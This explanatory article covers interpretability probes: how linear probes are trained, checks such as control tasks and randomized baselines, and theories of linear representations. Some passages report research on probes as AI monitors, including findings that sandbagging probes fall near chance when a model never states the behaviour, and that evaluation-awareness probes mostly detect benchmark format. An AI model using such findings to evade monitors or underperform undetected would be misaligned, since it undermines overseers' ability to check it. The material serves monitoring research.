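# Robust probes and theory-driven interpretability: how they work and whether they hold across neural networks

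## What is a probe, and what would make one robust?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether they contain information about some property of the input. The property might be a word's part of speech, the sentiment of a review, or whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. Training the probe does not change the network. Probes began as a research tool, but companies now also use them as monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind Google DeepMind's use of probes to catch cyber misuse of its Gemini models. Probes are attractive as monitors because the model already computes the activations, so the only extra computation is running the probe.

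### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A layer's output for a given input is its activation, a vector h. In a large language model, h has several thousand entries.

A language model first cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, the token's embedding. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the token's vector instead of replacing it, so the vector after layer ℓ is a running sum:

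h = embedding + the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to layer ℓ

This running sum is the residual stream, and most probes of language models take their input from it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026), for instance, uses this vector at the last token of each text.

### Training a linear probe

The method in its usual form goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. (In a review of the field, Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, finds slightly earlier examples from 2015, when Köhn and Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word embeddings.) Training one takes four steps:

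1. Collect inputs and label each one, for example 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one.
2. Run every input through the network and record the activation h at one layer.
3. Find a vector w and a number b such that the score w·h + b tends to be high for inputs with label 1 and low for the rest.
4. Score inputs that played no part in the fitting.

The most common way to do step 3 is logistic regression. It converts the score into a probability p between 0 and 1, and adjusts w and b to minimize the cross-entropy loss. This loss is −log p for a positive example and −log(1 − p) for a negative one. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

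Alain and Bengio used linear classifiers rather than more powerful ones because they were interested in how usable the information in a layer is. Later layers can't contain more information about the input than earlier ones, since they are computed from them, but they can arrange it in a more usable form. Similarly, a photograph of a lion and a printout of the file's raw code contain the same information, but a person can easily recognize the lion only in the photograph. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, probes for the object in the picture had an error rate of 94% after the first residual block and 31% after the last, and the error fell at almost every step in between.

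### A worked example

Suppose activations have only two entries, x and y. Three harmful training requests give (3, 1), (4, 3) and (5, 2), and three harmless ones give (1, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 1).

The simplest probe needs no iterative fitting. The harmful activations average to (4, 2) and the harmless ones to (1, 1). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the mean-difference direction, w = (3, 1), so the score is 3x + y + b. Halfway between the averages, at (2.5, 1.5), 3x + y equals 9, so setting b = −9 puts the cut-off, a score of zero, midway between the two classes. The table applies this probe to six new requests. Its last column is for a second probe, introduced below.

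| Held-out request | Activation (x, y) | Mean-difference score, 3x + y − 9 | Fisher score, 5x − y − 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (4, 1) | 4 | 8 |
| Harmful | (3, 3) | 3 | 1 |
| Harmful | (2, 1) | −2 | −2 |
| Harmless | (2, 4) | 1 | −5 |
| Harmless | (1, 2) | −4 | −8 |
| Harmless | (0, 2) | −7 | −13 |

The mean-difference probe puts four of the six requests on the right side of zero, an accuracy of 67%. Lowering the cut-off to −3 would get five right. Because accuracy depends on the cut-off, researchers often report AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. The harmful requests at 4 and 3 each score above all three harmless ones, and the one at −2 scores above two, so 8 of the 9 pairs are ranked correctly and the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Since b shifts every score equally, it doesn't affect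 AUROC.

The mean difference doesn't account for how the points in each class scatter around their average. In the training data, x and y tend to rise together within each class, so some of the variation in x is unrelated to class, and subtracting a little y cancels it. The Fisher discriminant makes this correction by multiplying the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. For these six training points, it gives the direction (5, −1). On the held-out requests, this direction ranks all nine pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 1. The six points are made up, so they aren't evidence about real networks, but they show that two people can make reasonable choices and get different probes from the same data.

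### Habit and theory

Besides a classifier, anyone who trains a probe has to choose a layer, a token position, a way of pooling over tokens and a training set. People usually make these choices out of habit.

Sometimes the habit is harmless. Sadeghi and Becker fixed a layer at about 44% of the depth of three language models, then checked ten depths. Averaged over the concepts they tested, their choice was within 0.004 AUROC of the best layer in every model. Token position can matter a lot more, and its effect seems hard to predict. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes probes for whether an answer has a short-term or a long-term outlook. The last token of a formatted chat prompt is a line break, identical for every input. Moving the probe from there to the last token of the answer's own text raised accuracy at the best layer from about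 93% to 99.2%. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), three positions around the end of the user's turn gave nearly identical results on the model Gemma-3-27B, while averaging over the tokens of the task did visibly worse.

Pooling means combining many tokens into one score. Kramár and colleagues' baseline linear probe averages the scores of all tokens, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses the average of the last eight prompt tokens, and Sadeghi and Becker found that the last token alone beat taking the maximum over tokens. Averaging can hide a few harmful tokens in a long text. Ten harmful tokens that score 5 each, among ten harmless ones at −1, average to 2. With 990 harmless tokens instead of ten, the average is −0.94, so the probe misses the harmful ones.

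A probe's accuracy can also depend on how the labels are defined. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy. When Nanda and colleagues relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. A researcher who tried only the first labels might have concluded that the network did not encode the board linearly.

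The designer of a theory-driven method first states assumptions about networks, then works out which methods those assumptions allow and derives predictions that can turn out false. The Fisher discriminant is a small example. If the activations of each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and both classes have the same covariance, then no score can have a higher AUROC than the Fisher discriminant computed from the true averages and covariance. So if a different probe reliably has a higher AUROC on plenty of data, something in the assumption is wrong. In practice, a covariance matrix with thousands of rows takes a great many examples to estimate, and with too few the estimate has no inverse. Lee and Kondor (2026) attempt something more ambitious in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. They object that researchers pick probe families ad hoc, and try to derive the whole family of admissible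 probes from a symmetry of the network.

The usual methods also rest on theoretical assumptions. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes this point about sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. They are trained without labels, but using them still assumes that the features of the network being studied are linear and that only a few are active at once. Some popular variants also assume that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. The mean-difference probe is what the Fisher formula produces when the scatter within each class is equal in all directions, so anyone who prefers this probe for its accuracy is assuming equal scatter, even if they don't say so. A theory-driven method differs in that its assumptions are written down, so others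 can check them.

### What can change under a probe

"Robust" has at least three meanings in this literature, depending on what changes: the data, the coordinates of the representation, or the model.

The most familiar change is a change of data. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a probe learned from and the data it meets later. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, sorts shifts by what stays the same. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right label for each input does not, as when users start to send much longer prompts. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on much longer ones. Under label shift, the examples within each class look the same as before, but the proportions of the classes change. This leaves AUROC unchanged but can still ruin a monitor. Suppose a probe flags 90%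 of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. If half of all requests are harmful, 99% of its flags are correct. If only one request in a thousand is harmful, about 8% of its flags are correct. Under concept shift, the right labels themselves change, as when a company rewrites its policy on what counts as harmful. No method can withstand every shift, so anyone who claims that a probe is robust has to specify the shift.

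*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a probe can also fail on new data. The probe may have learned a feature that merely correlated with the concept in training. For example, if most of the harmful training prompts involved role-play, a probe for role-play would have looked like a probe for harm. Or the network may encode the concept differently in different contexts, in which case cleaning up the training data will not produce one direction that works everywhere.

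Robustness to coordinates matters because a network's activations have no natural units or axes. If one layer's output h becomes Ah, for any invertible matrix A, and the next layer's weights W become WA⁻¹, then the next layer still receives WA⁻¹Ah = Wh. The network behaves identically, although the coordinates of its activations have changed. A probe that detects something about the network, rather than about the coordinates, should be unaffected by this change.

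If we multiply every y in the toy example by 10 and leave x alone, a linear probe with the old scores still exists, with direction (3, 0.1) instead of (3, 1). But recomputing the mean difference in the new coordinates gives (3, 10), which is equivalent to scoring requests by 3x + 100y in the old ones. The AUROC on the held-out requests drops from 0.89 to 0.22, far worse than guessing. The Fisher discriminant, when recomputed, ranks the requests as it did before. The family of linear probes is therefore stable under this change, but the mean difference, a popular way to choose a probe from that family, is not. Real models also differ in scale. Sadeghi and Becker measured an average within-class variance per entry of about 0.01 in a LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. An overall difference in scale like this does not harm the mean difference, which suffers only when some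 directions stretch more than others, but a fitting penalty tuned on one model makes no sense on the other.

The last kind of change is a change of model. Developers fine-tune their models, distil them (train one model to imitate another) and replace them, and a monitor that needs new labelled data each time is expensive to maintain. A change of model is harder for a probe to handle than a change of coordinates, because the new model may compute something different rather than represent the same thing differently. If the models are unrelated, the old probe may not fit the new one, since a vector w with 4,096 entries has no dot product with an activation vector of 3,840 entries. The probe then needs a map between the two spaces, and if it works, it may be unclear how much of the result is due to the probe and how much to the map.

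### What an accurate probe is evidence for

If a probe scores well on held-out data, the safest conclusion is that the property is *decodable*. Lee and colleagues define this to mean that, for a fixed model, layer, property and distribution of inputs, some linear readout of the activations has an expected error below a stated tolerance. Changing any of these makes a new claim that needs new evidence. To support even this conclusion, researchers use control tasks, which check whether the probe has just memorized its labels, and text-only baselines, which check whether the wording alone gives the answer away.

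A stronger claim is that the model *uses* the property. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, gives the example of a model that screens job applications. A probe might show that the applicant's gender is decodable from the activations, but not whether gender affects who gets rejected. Belinkov attributes this gap to the fact that the probe is trained after the model's training is over, and its score doesn't depend on what the model does with the activation next. Testing for use requires an intervention, such as removing the information or adding a vector to the activations (steering), and then checking whether the output changes. Robustness doesn't replace this test, because a gender probe that worked on every dataset and in ten different models would still show only that gender is decodable in those models, not whether any of them discriminates.

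Another claim is that the model *represents* the property, though researchers define this differently. Many call a property represented as soon as a probe can decode it. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, a property is represented only if the activations carry information about it, the model uses that information, and the activations can also *mis*represent it. In the hiring example, a researcher would patch the gender information from one application into the activations for another and check that the model now predictably treats the second applicant as having the wrong gender. On this account, representation is the most demanding of the three claims, and a probe alone can establish only that the activations carry the information.

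## How can an accurate probe mislead?

A high score on held-out data shows that a property is decodable, but that may reveal little about the network. The probe itself may compute most of the answer. The wording of the input may also be enough to predict the property, in which case a simple text classifier would score as well. Sometimes a probe scores just as high on a network with random weights. Many of the checks for these problems come from research on grammar, where good labels are plentiful and the shortcuts are easy to spot.

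### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector that depends on the sentence it appears in. A linear probe on ELMo's first contextual layer can label parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy. But most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe could score well by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. Testing on held-out sentences doesn't reveal this, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences.

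A control task measures how well the probe can memorize in this way:

1. For every word in the vocabulary, draw a random tag from the same 45 tags, about as often as each occurs in real text.
2. Relabel the text so that a word has its random tag everywhere. If "run" drew "adjective", it is an adjective in every sentence.
3. Train a probe of the same design on the random tags and test it on held-out text.
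4. Subtract this accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

Knowing grammar doesn't help with random tags, so the probe can only learn them word by word. Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with small neural networks that have one hidden layer:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
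| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so its small advantage on the real tags may come from memorizing more. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it left selectivity, the gap between accuracy on real and random tags, at 4.1 points.

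Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's second contextual layer had an accuracy of 96.6%, slightly lower than the first layer's, but a higher selectivity (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer because word identity is easier to read from it.

A control task only tests for the shortcut it is designed to imitate, so each new kind of data needs its own control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) will recover the answer. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, on average by 0.28 AUROC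 in a LLaMA model and 0.26 in a Qwen model.

Low selectivity is harder to interpret than high selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompt-based method reached 74.5% on random tags. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although another test had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can explain success on random tags. Each word always gets the same random tag, and activations carry information about which word they belong to, so a probe may do well on a control task because the representation makes words easy to recognize.

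### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort a probe needs to reach a given accuracy. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a trained probe that gives the correct label a probability p, Alice needs −log₂ p bits to send that label. This is 1 bit when p = 0.5 and about 0.015 bits when p = 0.99. The sum over the dataset equals the probe's cross-entropy loss. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total has to account for the probe too.

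The *online code* includes it indirectly. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without compression. Both of them train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, roughly doubling the data each time. A probe that needs many examples predicts the early blocks badly, which makes the code longer. The *variational code* pays for the weights directly:

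L = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, β is the distribution after training, and the expectation is over weights drawn from β. The first term is the length of the probe's description, and the second is the length of the labels' description given the probe.

On ELMo's context-free layer, a probe with two hidden layers was 93.7% accurate on the real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% accurate on the random ones. Judged by accuracy alone, the layer encodes the random tags better. But the description length, measured with an online code, was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. On the first contextual layer, it was 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. Voita and Titov repeated the context-free comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them,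 but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

This makes the result less sensitive to the size of the probe, but researchers still have to choose a family of probes. A short code shows only that the labels follow some simple pattern in the activations. For example, if the harmful prompts in a dataset all contain the same phrase, the labels will compress very well.

### Is a richer probe a worse one?

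Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. They take the purpose of probing to be estimating the mutual information between a representation R and a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before R is known, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Nobody can compute H(T|R) directly, but the expected cross-entropy of any probe is at least as large. Subtracting a probe's cross-entropy from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. Researchers should therefore use the best probe they can train, however complex. Pimentel and colleagues also see no reason to penalize memorization, since learning a language involves a lot of it.

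The same theory also makes probing look pointless. Processing a sentence can't add information about its grammar, and a model such as BERT, an early transformer, almost certainly gives different vectors to different sentences. In principle one could recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence did. Pimentel and colleagues accept this conclusion and recommend that researchers work on defining *ease of extraction* instead. BERT's vectors can't contain less information about parts of speech than the word's identity does, but in their Turkish experiments the estimate for BERT was 0.13 bits lower than for context-free word vectors. When data is limited, estimates from even strong probes can be far from the true value.

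Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Conditional probing* that mutual information is the wrong thing to estimate. Like Alain and Bengio, they are interested in how usable the information is, so they measure *V-information*, which counts only what a chosen family of functions V can extract. The remaining uncertainty H_V(Y|R) is the lowest expected loss that any function in V can achieve when predicting Y from R. V-information equals mutual information if V contains every function. If V contains only linear classifiers, later layers can have more V-information than earlier ones.

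On this account, a richer probe tests a different hypothesis, and whether that is a problem depends on the purpose. Someone trying to catch cyberattacks can use whichever probe catches the most, but a claim that a network encodes harm as a direction has to be tested with a linear probe, because linearity is part of the claim. The two sides also differ less in practice than in their arguments. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, found that randomizing the labels, as Hewitt and Liang do, is equivalent to controlling the representation, as Pimentel and colleagues do, as long as the control is random.

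### Text-only baselines and conditional probing

Even a very simple probe can score well by detecting surface wording, such as the word "exploit" in harmful prompts. To check for this, researchers can use a text-only baseline, a classifier that predicts the same labels without access to the network, for example from word counts. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the network computes anything beyond which words are present. The same comparison matters when developers move a probe to a successor model, since both models read the same words. The baseline has to be fairly simple, because a large language model reading the same text might match any probe, and that would not show that the wording alone was enough.

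*Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?* uses a related baseline that leaves out part of the input. It audits probes meant to detect whether the documents a model retrieved support its answer, which should require the documents. On a set of questions about long financial texts, the answer alone accounted for 80.6% of one probe's signal above baseline.

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's can hide what the network adds. In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt gives an example in which a context-free baseline tags 75% of the words in a sentence correctly but fails on words like "record", which can be a noun or a verb. If a representation encodes the part of speech only where it differs from the word's usual one, a probe on that representation gets 25% right. Subtraction then gives −50 points, even though the representation contains exactly the information the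 baseline lacks.

Conditional probing fixes this by giving the probe both inputs. With B for the baseline and R for the representation, the measure is:

Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

The zeros fill the space where R would go. In the example, the combined probe gets everything right, so the result is 100 − 75 = 25 points. The method also changed a finding about RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Ordinary baseline subtraction suggests that part-of-speech information fades in RoBERTa's later layers. Hewitt and colleagues found that only the part already available from the context-free embedding fades, while the information the network adds from context persists into much deeper layers.

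### Removing the textual evidence

Removing predictive words is another way to test whether a probe depends on wording. *The Illusion of Intent* reports probes for malicious intent that scored an AUROC of 1.0 on several language models, but below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed. The drop shows how much those probes depended on vocabulary, but the activations may still have contained information about intent. A probe with no information would score about 0.5. A probe that scores below 0.10 ranks nearly every pair of malicious and benign prompts in the wrong order, so the edited prompts still differed in a way it could detect.

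A probe can score well by detecting a prompt's format, just as it can by detecting vocabulary. Some researchers have used probes to argue that language models can tell when they are being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* uses a two-by-two set of datasets and rewritten prompts to partly separate whether a prompt is a test from whether it looks like one. The probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured layout typical of benchmarks and failed to generalize across free-form prompts.

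*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (Boxo, Neelappa and Raval, 2026) tested probes as monitors for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task), sycophancy and bias. In such experiments, the text often states the behaviour outright. For example, a system prompt may tell the model to underperform, or the model may mention its plan in its chain of thought. When the researchers filtered out the tokens containing this evidence, as is already standard in evaluations of monitors that read only a model's output, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

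Filtering tokens is an imperfect test in a transformer, because attention may already have copied information from them into the activations of other tokens. Boxo and colleagues therefore also trained *model organisms* (models built to show a behaviour so that researchers can study it) whose outputs never mention the behaviour. For bias, the AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation. For sandbagging, it was 0.51, compared with 0.89, so the probe did little better than chance. Some of the drop could be due to the change of model, since training a model organism changes its activations as well as its text. Still, the result counts against this kind of monitor, because the main reason to look at activations is to catch sandbagging that a monitor reading the model's text would miss.

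### Untrained networks

A probe can be accurate even on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's context-free word vectors through one and fitted a linear probe to the output. The probe tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, almost the same as a probe on ELMo's second contextual layer. Random layers tend to scramble information about the words without destroying it, and a probe can learn to undo much of the scrambling. Selectivity separated the two networks more clearly than accuracy, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer.

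Description length was more reliable than accuracy when Voita and Titov compared trained and randomized versions of ELMo on seven language tasks. The trained network gave shorter codes in nearly every case. The exception was coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing) at the second layer, where the trained network's variational code was slightly longer, at 56.8 kilobits against 54.3, though its online code was still shorter.

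In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem extends well beyond probes. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses at the time found regions of its brain that predicted social emotions. Méloux and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders, attribution methods and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of randomly initialized networks.

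The paper proposes a significance test. Researchers apply the same method to B randomized networks, count the number k that score at least as high as the trained one, and compute:

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 randomized networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 randomized networks each:

- For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT easily beat random guessing. None was significantly better than probes on randomized networks, though the later layers were moving in that direction.
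- For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers passed.
- For the latitude and longitude of places, linear probes on the word embeddings of Pythia-160M, a small language model, already explained about 45% of the variance. Randomized layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers raised it slightly, and the last ones were clearly better than their randomized counterparts.

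The sentiment result makes sense because even a random embedding gives each word its own vector. The average over a review therefore still reflects which words it contains, and words like "awful" are strong clues to sentiment. An untrained network thus works much like a text-only baseline. A layer that fails the test may still contain the information, but the researchers haven't shown that training put it there. The sentiment experiment also used only 1,000 sentences.

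The type of randomization also affects which claims can be tested. Among the options that need less computation, Méloux and colleagues list rotating all of a layer's activations at random. A linear probe refitted after the rotation can reach exactly the same accuracy, so this option can test claims about individual neurons but not about linear decodability.

Méloux and colleagues treat every explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. A researcher should specify which questions about the network to answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure error. For a linear probe, the questions are about input labels, the allowed explanations are linear classifiers, and the error is the classification loss. The task is *identifiable* if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences that don't matter. Probing often isn't identifiable, for instance when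 role-play always accompanies harm in the data, and more data of the same kind won't help. In such cases, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report the whole set of explanations that fit.

They also respond to the objection that interpretability needs better methods, not more statistics. They answer that many of the better methods, including restricted probes and random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case. A more practical objection is that a tool should be judged by whether it is useful. They reply that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce spurious findings ("dead salmons") if it has no comparison with chance. For a deployed monitor, however, the objection is partly right, because a probe that catches misuse on new data is useful even if a probe on a randomized network does equally well. In that case, though, a text classifier that needs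 little compute might be enough.

### What each check leaves open

Each check rules out one explanation of a high score, but none of them replaces a causal test.

| Check | A good result rules out | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Control task | The probe memorized labels through the shortcut that the control imitates, such as word identity | Any shortcut that the control doesn't imitate |
| Description length | The score depended on a very complex probe or a great deal of data | A simple pattern that only correlates with the property |
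| Text-only baseline or conditional probing | The chosen text features explain the whole score | Cues in the text that the baseline can't pick up |
| Removing textual evidence | The probe needed the removed words | Clues elsewhere in the text, or copied into other tokens' activations |
| Untrained networks | The input and the architecture are enough for the score | Whether training produced the property or something correlated with it |

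## Why would a network represent concepts as directions?

A linear probe can find a concept only if some direction in activation space tracks it. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions. The idea goes back to word vectors. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that mentioned the hypothesis by name in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method, without testing whether it's true.

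The strong form of the hypothesis is that networks represent *all* the features they use as linear directions, while the weak form is that they represent *some* features this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, finds support for the weak form in the success of linear probes and steering, but treats linearity as a useful approximation rather than a universal law.

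### Decodable or parallel?

One way to write the hypothesis down, from *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), is as a sum:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

If each concept present in the input adds its own fixed vector to the activation, then switching one concept on moves the activation by the same amount in the same direction, whatever else the input contains. This is a stronger condition than decodability, because a probe can separate two classes even when the concept moves the activation in different directions in different contexts.

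The difference matters for robustness. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, consider a network that sees squares and circles, each red or blue. Let u_red be the average activation for red squares minus that for red circles, and define u_blue likewise. The cosine similarity α between them is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular. Suppose someone fits a shape probe to red objects only and then uses it on blue ones, after moving the cut-off to the middle of the blue data. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, its error rate is about

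Φ(−α‖u_blue‖ / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the spread of the blue scores within each class. If ‖u_blue‖ is four times σ, the error is 2% at α = 1, 16% at α = 0.5 and 50% at α = 0. So a theory that explains why these differences are parallel would also explain why a probe trained in one context works in another.

### Explanations from training

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, derive directions from next-token prediction. They assume that a set of hidden yes-or-no concepts determines each token. A context fixes some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so the next word could be "king" or "queen". The network gives the context a vector f and each possible next token a vector g, and the token's probability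 is proportional to exp(f·g). This means that

ln [p(king) / p(queen)] = f · (g(king) − g(queen))

Suppose gender is independent of every other concept. Then the odds of male to female are the same in every context that leaves gender open, whether the words are "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". The difference vectors for the two pairs therefore have the same dot product with the vector f of every such context, so they are equal except for components orthogonal to all of these f.

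Real concepts are rarely independent, so Jiang and colleagues give a second argument, based on gradient descent. When a context does settle the gender, the probability of the wrong word must approach zero, so the dot product above must grow without limit. In this kind of binary classification problem, gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest margin. That direction depends on the context vectors and not on the word pair, so all the gender differences end up parallel. The proof covers a simplified piece of training that involves one concept. When the context vectors are also trained, it assumes that all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long.

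In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between differences in the token vectors was at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2, matching concepts were better aligned than mismatched ones, but the similarities were lower than in the simulations.

Yang and colleagues have a theory of why the alignment might stay imperfect. They solve the training of a two-layer linear network exactly, under symmetry assumptions about the data. Besides shape and colour, the data may contain an interaction, meaning something that red squares share with blue circles but not with the other objects. Let ν be the strength of this interaction divided by the strength of the shape signal, with νₓ for the inputs and ν_y for the training targets. At the end of training,

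α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

The differences become perfectly parallel if either the inputs or the targets have no interaction. If both ratios are 0.25, α is only 0.6. People who design labels by hand can keep ν_y near zero, but it may be substantial in next-token prediction, because the target is whichever word came next.

They also prove that two common types of nonlinearity can't improve a positive alignment in very wide two-layer networks, and usually weaken it. To test this on a real model, they removed the nonlinearity from the feed-forward block just before the final activations of Gemma 4 E2B. Alignment rose for all 18 bilingual concepts they tried (such as English versus Spanish), as the theory predicts. Probes gained only about one percentage point of accuracy on average, so this nonlinearity was not a large obstacle to generalization.

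### Explanations from identifiability

Even if training favours directions, different networks could in principle make the same predictions with very different activations. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, ask whether two models that assign identical probabilities to every next token must share their linear properties. They don't assume any hidden concepts. They prove that the vectors g(easiest) − g(easy) and g(luckiest) − g(lucky) are parallel, within the subspace that affects predictions, exactly when there is a fixed number β ≠ 0 such that in every context

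log [p(easy) / p(easiest)] = β · log [p(lucky) / p(luckiest)]

This equation contains only the model's outputs, so any other model with the same predictions must also have parallel differences of this kind. Under further conditions, the same holds for some linear probes, such as one that predicts from a text's activation how the model would answer "Is the text written in English?". This is because two such models have the same vectors up to an invertible linear map, ignoring components that don't affect predictions.

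The result could explain why researchers keep finding linear structure in new models, but not why the first model had it. It also applies only to models that make exactly the same predictions, which separately trained models don't. Even then, it allows the vectors to vary widely outside the relevant subspace, where the variation doesn't affect predictions, yet researchers who plot whole vectors tend to see parallel differences. Marconato and colleagues suggest that something besides the predictions, perhaps the training algorithm or the architecture, rules out the messier models.

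Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, bring hidden concepts back and derive a formula for the last layer's activation:

f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c | x)] + b

The bracket is a list of log-probabilities, one for each possible combination of concept values c given the text x. Because A and b are the same for every text, two texts that differ only in one yes-or-no concept have activations that differ along one direction. The approximation requires that the context and next token together almost determine the concepts, that the token vectors are diverse enough to span the space, and that the likely concepts don't change much between certain tokens.

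Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the formula by computing a difference vector and the weights of a linear classifier for each of 27 concepts. In LLaMA-2 and Pythia models, each classifier's weights aligned with its own concept's difference vector and much less with the others. This is weak evidence for the formula, since both directions came from the same word pairs. Lee and colleagues also cite work showing that even the vectors of random concepts are nearly perpendicular in spaces with this many dimensions.

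### The explanation from architecture

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the design of a transformer makes directions necessary. Information leaves the residual stream through matrices. An attention block multiplies activations by two matrices to carry information from one token to another, and the unembedding matrix turns the final activation into a score for each possible next token. Let W be either of these linear interfaces. Saurez and colleagues call a feature *communicable* if it meets two conditions:

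- At least two different contexts share the same value of the feature.
- Some fixed linear readout φ recovers the feature's value from Wh in every context.

Their Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem is that every communicable feature has a subspace, the same in all contexts, that contains the feature-relevant part of the activation. The idea of the proof is short:

1. Combine the readout and the interface into one vector, w = Wᵀφ. The feature's score in context c is then w·h(c).
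2. Two contexts with the same value of the feature get the same score, so the difference between their activations is perpendicular to w.
3. Split each activation into a part along w and a part perpendicular to it. Only the part along w affects the score, and it lies on the same line in every context.

For example, let w = (3, 1), and suppose "France" gives the activation (1, 4) and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" gives (2, 1). Both have a dot product of 7 with w. The difference between them, (1, −3), is perpendicular to w, so it doesn't affect the readout.

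Saurez and colleagues also tested what happens without a linear interface at the output. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the usual linear unembedding. This nonlinear head reached about 95% accuracy on validation data, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%, compared with about 1% for guessing. In runs with some other random seeds, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded as well.

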